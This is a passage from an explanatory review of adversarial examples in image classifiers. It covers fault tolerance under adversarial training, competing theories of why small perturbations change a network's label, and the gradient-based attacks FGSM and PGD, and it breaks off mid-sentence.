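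Failures become about 34 times rarer, provided the voting circuit itself works.

If the hardware is perfect but 1% of the incoming images are adversarial examples that fool this network, identical copies all return the same wrong label on those images. The vote therefore fails on 1% of images, no matter how many copies are used.

Networks trained separately, or built to different designs, recover some of the benefit. If an attacker computes a perturbation that fools one of three such networks, and each of the other two independently gives the same wrong label with probability t, the vote fails with probability 1 − (1 − t)². That is 19% if t is 0.1 and 75% if t is 0.5, compared with 100% for identical copies. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, which raises t and reduces the gain. An attacker who has all three networks can also search for one perturbation that fools at least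 two of them.

Networks that differ from one another are also attractive for hardware protection, because they can be small. In a design by Liu and colleagues, several lightweight networks vote in place of three copies of a large one. This design corrects most of the wrong predictions that transient faults cause.

Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, go further and use only one small network, as a checker. If its label differs from the main network's, the system runs the main network again and accepts the second answer, whatever it is. In their worked example, a checker with 5% of the main network's size and 92% accuracy adds about 13% to the computation: 5% for the checker itself and 8% for the reruns it triggers. A checker with 1% of the size and 80% accuracy costs more, about 21%, because it triggers so many reruns. On four image datasets, the method removed up to 90% of the risk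 from hardware faults for about 10% more computation. (Risk here takes account of how dangerous each mistake is, since reading "stop" as "yield" is worse than the opposite.)

The rerun works because a transient fault is very unlikely to occur twice in a row, as Li and colleagues explicitly assume. An adversarial image is the same on the rerun, so although the checker might correctly answer "panda", the main network would answer "gibbon" again and the system would accept it. Li and colleagues designed DeepDyve for faults inside the system and exclude malicious inputs from their threat model. A designer could instead raise an alarm whenever the disagreement persists after the rerun, but with the 92% checker, about 8% of ordinary images would trigger it.

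### Hardware faults after adversarial training

Adversarial training, the most common defence against adversarial examples, trains a network on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. If this made networks more robust in general, it should also help with hardware faults. Fasfous and colleagues ran about ten million bit-flip experiments to test this.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and two 8-bit networks with 20 and 56 layers. The researchers ran the networks on a real accelerator circuit and, as it computed, flipped bits in the weights or in the values passing between layers. A failure meant that a network's label differed from the one it gave without flips, whether or not that label was right. The attack in the third column took 20 gradient steps.

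| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean failure rate with bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, ordinary | 92.0% | 1.0% | 0.29 |
| ResNet20, adversarial | 81.6% | 72.9% | 0.47 |
| ResNet20, adversarial with strong weight decay | 77.7% | 70.4% | 0.40 |
| ResNet56, ordinary | 92.9% | 4.5% | 0.22 |
| ResNet56, adversarial | 82.7% | 72.7% | 0.43 |
| ResNet56, adversarial with strong weight decay | 83.4% | 74.7% | 0.36 |

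Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack but made failures from hardware faults much more common, nearly doubling their rate in the deeper network. Fasfous and colleagues attribute this increase to the scaling factors. Adversarial training widened the range of values inside the networks, so each of the 256 available integers had to cover a wider interval, and the scaling factors in some layers became about seven times larger. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes the real value by 0.64 if the scaling factor v is 0.01, but by 4.48 if v is 0.07.

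Strong weight decay returned the scaling factors of the main layers to ordinary levels but restored only part of the lost tolerance. Bit flips in the values between layers became less harmful, while flips in the weights became slightly more harmful. Fasfous and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to other trained parameters that weight decay does not directly shrink.

The failure rates are far higher than those of any working device. Even the mildest setting flipped a bit in one of every 500 computations on the affected circuits. The ten million experiments come from only nine networks, each tested with 90 fault patterns on 10,000 images. They measure those networks very precisely but give little information about how much the result would vary if the networks were retrained.

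Other groups have found effects in the same direction with different faults. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, report that adversarially trained networks are at least as vulnerable to small changes in their weights as ordinary ones. They propose a training penalty that improves robustness when an attacker changes both the input and the weights. Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, also conclude that adversarial training lowers fault tolerance. Their evidence is weaker because they compare networks mainly by the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap measures overfitting, which other researchers have linked to fault tolerance, but it doesn't measure how often networks fail under faults.

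In a more recent and much smaller test, *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) trained a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and set a growing share of its weights to zero to imitate stuck memory cells. Clean accuracy fell sooner in the adversarially trained version than in the version without adversarial training, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights had failed.

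Results varied widely between runs. With 40% of the weights at zero, the adversarially trained network averaged 70.4% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31.1 points and a standard error of about 14. Networks from which Dangarikar and Merkel had first pruned the smallest 40% of the weights averaged 93.6% at the same fault rate, and those with 80% pruned averaged 72.4%. This pattern has no obvious explanation. Dangarikar and Merkel think the results depend heavily on which weights fail, and they ask readers to treat them as trends rather than precise effects. The adversarially trained networks also had five more passes through the training data than the ordinary ones, which may explain some of the difference.

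Scaling factors can't be the whole explanation, because this network used floating-point weights and setting a weight to zero never produces a huge value. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training places the boundary between classes more carefully, and that missing weights push it back towards the images. They say their results fit this idea but don't prove it.

### Training on bit errors

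Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) began with a hardware problem in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*. Lowering the voltage of memory saves energy but makes bit errors exponentially more common. A network that could tolerate errors in 1% of its weight bits would cut on-chip memory energy by roughly 30%. In a network without special training, errors at that rate raised CIFAR-10 test error from 4.3% to 32%.

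Their training method limits every weight to a narrow range and, at each step, also computes the loss on a copy of the network with randomly flipped bits. The resulting network had a test error of 6.4% with 1% of its bits wrong and 4.6% with none. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), networks trained with injected faults were exactly as accurate as ordinary ones when no faults occurred, although the researchers assumed that the hardware would protect the most sensitive 32-bit parts.

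Stutz and colleagues argue that limiting weights to a narrow range helps because a network with no large weights has to rely on many small ones, so each matters less. Shrinking all the weights does not usually make the network's decision safer, because the errors shrink in the same proportion. If they are right, the larger scaling factors in Fasfous and colleagues' networks may do harm mainly where a few extreme values stretch the range and most values stay small.

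Training on random bit flips also gave some protection against flips chosen by an attacker. The next table gives the highest CIFAR-10 test error that Stutz and colleagues found when an attacker could flip up to the stated number of bits. Random guessing would give an error of 90%.

| Training | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.9% | 91.2% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
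| Limited weights | 5.3% | 20.5% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Limited weights and random flips | 5.4% | 14.7% | 33.9% | 80.4% |
| Limited weights and chosen flips | 5.5% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 77.4% |

Training on random bit flips can help a network withstand flips chosen by an attacker, but training on random noise generally doesn't protect it against adversarial inputs. Stutz and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of bits flipped, which was about 880,000 at a time in the random training and at most 640 in the attack. The benefit also depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, adding random flips to the training made the error slightly worse against 80 chosen flips, and every method failed against 320.

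Rakin and colleagues had earlier found that training on chosen bit flips didn't help. They used only one flip per batch of images, whereas Stutz and colleagues used up to 160 and also limited the weights, which probably explains the different outcomes. Protection against worst-case changes to the weights doesn't always extend to random ones. In a test reported in *NeuralFuse* (2023), a network trained against worst-case weight changes performed poorly under random bit errors.

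Training on weight errors did not protect the network against errors in its input. When Stutz and colleagues flipped 0.1% of the bits in the images, test error was about 11% with or without this training. It fell to 7.7% only when they flipped image bits during training too. These errors were random, and there is little reason to expect a network that cannot handle them to resist changes chosen by an attacker.

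Analog chips are an exception to the general pattern, because an imperfection in their hardware acts as a mild defence against adversarial inputs. They calculate with physical quantities such as electric current, and their circuits add random noise to the results. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) reports that adversarial inputs were less effective on such a chip than on a digital accelerator, even when the researchers computed them using the chip itself. However, noise also makes gradients harder to estimate, so an attacker who averaged over many runs might do better.

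### How far the small studies generalise

Several groups have found that adversarial training lowers a network's tolerance of hardware faults. The result holds across several network designs and three kinds of fault (flipped bits, zeroed weights and small weight changes), so it is unlikely to be a fluke for small image classifiers. The size of the effect is much less certain, because the direct comparisons by Fasfous and colleagues and by Dangarikar and Merkel use tiny images and fault rates far above those of normal operation. The best remedy so far recovers only part of the lost tolerance.

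Larger and newer studies tend to cover only hardware faults. Debnath and colleagues tested five well-known image networks, including VGG16, on simulated combinations of two kinds of chip. Taking each layer's sensitivity into account when assigning it to a chip raised accuracy under faults by an average of 9.8 percentage points and increased delay by about 2%. They explicitly excluded adversarial inputs. The OPT-125M trials covered a language model but tested only bit flips. Nobody seems to have repeated Fasfous and colleagues' comparison on a large language model, or on a network trained adversarially on full-size photographs.

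## Why small input changes alter the answer

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews the rival theories of why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples and finds no consensus. According to Serban and colleagues, Szegedy's group first suspected that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets of the input space that random sampling almost never reaches. This suggested that the network's function was very irregular, whereas the next explanation relied on nearly the opposite property.

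### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The score of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. With an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker does best by raising every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every pixel that has a negative weight by ε. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

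ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn.

Suppose a grey image has 100 by 100 pixels, so n = 10,000, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range. If every pixel changes by that amount, with the same sign as its weight, each adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, and together they add 1.0. If the changes have the same size but random signs, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The aligned perturbation is therefore 100 times as effective as the random one. In general the ratio is √n, so it grows with the number of pixels.

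Whether a shift of 1.0 changes the label depends on how much scores vary across ordinary images. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would also have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the attack would move it by four standard deviations. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together, which can widen the spread of scores and make the shift smaller by comparison.

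Designers keep deep networks close to linear because such networks are easier to train. The most common nonlinear step, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs is therefore linear in pieces, with a bend wherever one of its internal sums changes sign.

Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as if it were linear, and they took its success as evidence that linearity makes networks vulnerable. On a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of ±ε in every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, hardly better than the 89.4% for the network without this training, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel.

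Linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin showed in 2016 that some linear classifiers are not sensitive to them. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes tilts along directions in which the images hardly vary, until it passes close to the images. This tilt barely reduces accuracy on ordinary images, because few of them lie where the boundary has moved. They regarded it as a kind of overfitting.

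*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by computing where a network bends along a straight line through the input space. An image and its adversarial version did not lie on the same linear piece, as they would have if the linear explanation were exact. The line towards the adversarial image also crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found that linearity made networks more confident in their wrong answers but might not account for the loss of accuracy. Linearity had a stronger effect in combination with the rule that a network's class probabilities must add up to one.

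Because of these bends, the network does not behave as a single linear function all the way from the panda image to the altered image it labels a gibbon. But the effects of thousands of small input changes can still add up across several linear pieces if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction from one piece to the next. This argument doesn't explain why training produces weights that make the network so sensitive to patterns people cannot see.

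### Errors in high-dimensional space

Another group of explanations focuses more on the geometry of the input space than on the network. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduces a task simple enough to analyse exactly. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere a point is on.

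"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers that was trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. It trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack then moved each point along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

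A theorem explains much of this. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong and d the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on d that is approximately

d ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so in 500 dimensions the average distance can be at most about 0.10. For an error rate of one in ten million the limit is about 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times more accurate only slightly more than doubles the distance.

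The limit holds for any classifier because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator. Suppose all the errors form a cap around the north pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from everything else. To contain 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach nearly to the equator, so most points on the sphere are close to the cap's edge. Three quite different networks came close to this limit in the experiments.

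A second, simpler network shows that a classifier can be right almost all the time even when its boundary is wrong. The boundary is an ellipsoid, and it separates the two spheres perfectly if all 500 of its axes end between them. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million test points, although well over half of the axes had the wrong length. The errors on different axes cancelled out for a typical point, but an attacker could cause a mistake by moving a point towards the worst axes. With 50 million training points, all 500 axes ended between the spheres and the adversarial examples disappeared.

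The geometry therefore makes rare errors dangerous but not inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns from a modest number of examples to classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack. The method uses the distances between points, which are nearly always close to 1.41 for two points on the inner sphere and 1.84 for two on the outer one.

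Real images also behave differently from spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer than the geometry required. Developers could therefore, in principle, make such a network much more robust without first making it more accurate.

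Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, brought the argument closer to real photographs by looking at errors on noisy images. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in every value makes the classifier err with probability μ. The distance to the nearest error is then

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

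A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so a noisy copy with σ = 0.1 lies about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original in the L2 norm. If the classifier mislabels 1% of such copies, the formula predicts that the nearest error is 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. Ford and colleagues measured the error rate under noise and the distance to the nearest error for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most images fell near the predicted line. In one ImageNet example, the classifier labeled a panda a "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of noisy copies with σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an "indri" error at 0.024, so the rate of noise errors for one class is a poor guide to how close the errors for other classes are.

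This helps explain why training on random noise had so little effect in Goodfellow's experiment. By the formula, a classifier that must resist an attack of a given L2 size on an MNIST digit needs an error rate below 1% under noise about 12 times as large. Goodfellow's noise was about the same size as the attack. Ford and colleagues trained with much stronger noise and moved the errors farther from the inputs, though adversarial training moved them more.

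The connection to noise only partly explains adversarial examples, because the noise errors need an explanation too. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a large comparison that varied image size within matched datasets, supports the role of dimension. It reports that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the dimension rose, for both ordinary and more robust networks.

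### Too little training data

A network may also be vulnerable because it was trained on too few examples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this can happen even in a very simple setting. The two classes have average images θ and −θ, and every example is its class average plus bell-curve noise. In a single pixel, the noise can be much larger than the difference between the classes, but with many pixels the classes are still easy to tell apart.

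In this setting a classifier can reach 99% accuracy after seeing a single labelled image, which it simply uses as its weights. To be robust against L∞ perturbations of size ε, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows roughly as

ε²√n,

where n is again the number of pixels. An image with 16 times as many pixels therefore needs about four times as many examples.

In a linear model, weights copied from one noisy image are mostly noise. On new images, the mistakes in different weights tend to cancel, so accuracy is high. But an attacker can push every pixel in the direction of its weight and make the mistakes add up. Averaging over N examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √N, which also reduces the attacker's advantage.

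Real networks show a similar gap. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on adversarial versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, it learned to classify nearly all of them correctly, but its robust accuracy on new images was only 47%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends heavily on the images. In a second model of the data, every pixel is either −1 or +1, and a classifier that first rounds each pixel to the nearer value removes any small perturbation. It then needs no more examples to be robust than to be accurate. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Progress on MNIST may therefore be weak evidence of progress on photographs.

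The theorem proves that robust learning can require more data, but it does not prove that existing networks are vulnerable because they have too little data. In this model, at perturbation budgets where a robust classifier exists, an adversarial example is also useless as a training example for the class it imitates. In experiments on real images, adversarial examples were useful for this purpose.

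### Useful patterns that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that an adversarial perturbation often changes something that really does help to identify the object. A feature, in their definition, is any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker may choose the worst permitted perturbation of each image:

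E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature is non-robust if it helps classify ordinary inputs but a small change to the input can make it misleading. Suppose one measurement averages +2 in cats and −2 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.02 in cats and −0.02 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Each identifies about 98% of the animals correctly. But a shift of 0.04 can move a typical cat's second measurement to the dog average, while the same shift hardly affects the first. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor the first measurement over the second.

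Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea by building two training sets. For the first, they recorded the values in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then altered an unrelated image over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same values, and gave it the original image's label. Any feature that the network did not use still came from the unrelated image, so it was useless for predicting the label. They made the second set, a control, in the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set by ordinary methods and tested them on the original test images.

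| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, features of the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, features of the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows considerable robustness in a network that never saw an adversarial example. The last row shows that the copying procedure did not create this robustness. Networks of a different design gave the same results, so the images probably did not just encode the first network's weights. However, the new training set transferred only part of the robustness, especially at the larger budget.

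In the second, more surprising experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled it with that class. In one version they chose the class at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". Nearly all the labels look wrong to a person. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

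| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet images in nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained on perturbed images with shifted labels, in which cats were labeled "deer", classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned to recognize cats by the features people see, it would have called the cats in the test set "deer" and been wrong every time. It must have learned about deer from the perturbations that had made the cats look like deer to another network.

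This could also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar images are likely to find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a linear classifier on the random labels using only provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so some of the 63.3% may come from such traces. With shifted labels it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% figure, though lower, is stronger evidence for non-robust features.

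*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify correctly from a completely mislabelled training set, even when the images are unaltered. Wallace considered the experiment with perturbed images a special case of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, who ran that experiment, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such wrong labels carry information about real features. For example, a moderately good network may label a horse on green grass a "frog" because frogs often appear against green, and a second network can learn that association from the mistake. On this reading, Wallace's result extends theirs more than it undermines it.

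*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are beyond predicting labels. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should also be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, contributed the most informative of the *Distill* comments, because he built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He trained a network f and ten others of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting points. An ordinary targeted attack looks for a perturbation that lowers the loss of f for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers the sum

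J(f, x, t) + average of J(fᵢ, x, y),

where J is the loss for the stated label. The second term is small only if the other ten networks still give the correct answer y. The attack therefore has to fool f in a way that does not fool them.

| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255 | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
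| Accuracy of a network trained on the results with shifted labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last row shows the experiment repeated with every cat labelled "deer". The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned what a person would learn from them, so it called most cats "deer" and scored 2.5% on the correct labels.

Nakkiran also constructed a problem with no fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand perturbations of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a perturbation of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. Its function became steep only when it had to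 fit individual mislabelled images. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, later proved that fitting wrong labels causes adversarial vulnerability under any distribution of data.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results but said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples were features, only that removing bugs would not be enough. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples fit their explanation of transfer, since perturbations without useful features did not carry over to other networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes perturbations that use such features from those that don't, and calls the latter "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one set of weights. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who has to work on a substitute model, like those who evaded the PDF detector, needs perturbations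 that transfer, and these seem to be mostly the ones that use useful features.

### More features than dimensions

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have proposed an explanation based on how networks store features. They often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's values. A layer with 20 values has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can store 100 features if their directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works well as long as only a few features are active at once.

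When the directions of two features overlap, activating one also produces a weak false signal for the other. Networks learn to filter out weak signals by subtracting a threshold. But if a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and an attacker activates each of those by 0.05, each produces a false signal of 0.005. Together these add up to 0.5, which may be well above the threshold. The linear argument adds up small effects in the same way, but across pixels instead of features.

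In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues found that the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial examples rose in step with the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much this explained in practice.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extends this idea with toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 values and then try to reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features a network stores. Gorton and Lewis varied this rarity to control the amount of superposition, and vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition. Vulnerability dipped where features paired up in exactly opposite directions, which causes little interference. Conversely, training the toy networks on adversarial examples reduced the number of features per dimension.

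For a real network, the researchers used versions of ResNet-18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's values from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt the values of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. In the last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

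The evidence from ResNet-18 is suggestive but indirect, because Gorton and Lewis could change the network's robustness but not its superposition. They therefore could not test whether reducing superposition makes a real network more robust. The count of active features is also hard to interpret, since a single-step attack raised it only from 126 to 128 in the last stage, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may describe unusual values poorly, whatever caused them.

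Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect this work with non-robust features. He used the same kind of toy network but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, so that the weak ones represented non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of these levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding fragile features, which leaves fewer to store.

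The exactness of the result is less impressive given the size of the attack. The attack could change the input by up to a tenth of its average size, or about 0.9 at the highest level of rarity, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2. This was enough to erase or imitate any weak feature several times over, so a network trained against the attack gained little by keeping those features. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes is possible, but as Elimadi acknowledges, whether it operates in real networks is still open.

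### Whether people respond to the same perturbations

A perturbation too small to change a person's considered answer may still influence them. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) selected perturbations that transferred strongly between many networks and adapted the networks to imitate the first stages of human vision. The resulting images influenced the answers of people who had limited time to respond. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle perturbations made for networks can influence what people perceive.

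These results support the view that some perturbations alter real features of the image, since a flaw specific to one network's weights should not affect human perception. The effect on people's choices is still much weaker than the effect on an undefended network, which fails almost completely.

Experiments with more obvious manipulations have produced conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could reliably predict the labels machines would give a wide range of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and seemed to reflect educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When the researchers controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers, agreement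 fell almost to chance.

If networks fail because they use different features from people, making them more like the brain should help. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes networks trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual system. These networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, and matching later visual areas helped more than matching early ones. Networks matched to random signals, or to brain responses to the wrong images, were less robust. However, a network can be robust without sorting images into categories as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

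### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations address different parts of the question. The linear argument describes how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. Non-robust features would explain why training produces weights that respond to those changes, and superposition describes how a network might store the features. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that their view implies a need for more data, because a network that has to ignore non-robust features gets less information from each image.

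They differ more in what they predict.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Attacks that follow the gradient gain strength as the number of pixels grows | Supported, but networks bend more than the simple version allows |
| High-dimensional geometry | Errors move farther away only as they become rarer | Proved for spheres; on MNIST there is room to improve robustness first |
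| Errors under noise | More robust networks also make fewer errors under random noise | Supported on CIFAR-10 |
| Too little data | Robust accuracy keeps rising with more data after clean accuracy levels off | Supported on SVHN |
| Non-robust features | Perturbations transfer and can teach a new network the real classes | True of ordinary attacks, false of Nakkiran's |
| Fitting wrong labels | Cleaner labels or shorter training makes networks more robust | Shown on black and white squares |
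| Superposition | Storing fewer features per dimension makes a network more robust | Shown only in toy networks |

The number of pixels and the design of the network cannot fully explain why small input changes alter the answer. Ilyas and colleagues made a robust training set with images of the same size as the originals, and the networks they trained on it by ordinary methods were much harder to fool, so something in the training images must also matter.

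Explanations of adversarial vulnerability disagree most sharply about what will happen as networks improve. If vulnerability comes mainly from overfitting or rare errors, better training and more data should gradually remove it. If it comes from features that are useful but fragile, training only for accuracy will tend to preserve them. Gorton and Lewis are more pessimistic, arguing from superposition that a robust network must give up some of its capacity to store features. Ilyas and colleagues describe cases in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces one that is only accurate.

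## How adversarial examples are computed

An attacker with a budget ε has an optimisation problem to solve:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1. The loss J of a deep network has many separate peaks, and no formula gives the highest one, so attackers have to search. How they search depends mostly on whether they can obtain gradients, class scores, labels or nothing at all from the model.

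### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method treats the loss as a straight line near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

The gradient now plays the part that the weights play in a linear classifier, so under an L∞ budget the attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

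The fast gradient sign method requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that the method is exact for a linear classifier with two classes, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. In a deep network, the method relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which can be inaccurate over a large step.

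Suppose an "image" is a single number x. Its margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, is

m(x) = 0.05 − x + 4x².

The classifier labels the image correctly as long as the margin m is positive. The image starts at x = 0, and the attacker moves x, by at most ε = 0.3, in whichever direction lowers m.

| x | Margin | Slope of the margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −1.0 | correct |
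| 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.2 | wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | +0.6 | correct |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | +1.4 | correct |

At x = 0 the margin is 0.05 and its slope is −1, so a linear approximation gives a margin of −0.25 after a full step to x = 0.3. The actual margin there is 0.11, higher than at the start, so the attack fails. The step goes past the adversarial examples, which all lie between about x = 0.069 and x = 0.181.

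### Many small steps

A step of 0.1 reaches an adversarial example, with a margin of −0.01. The slope there is still negative, so the next step moves to 0.2, where the margin is 0.01 and the label is correct again. The slope at 0.2 is positive, so the search returns to 0.1. It keeps alternating between the two points and is at 0.2 after ten steps. An attack must therefore keep the best point it has found, because returning only the last point would count as a failure even though the search had reached an adversarial example five times.

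Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps of size α and, like the attack by Biggio and colleagues, moves the result back within the budget whenever it goes too far:

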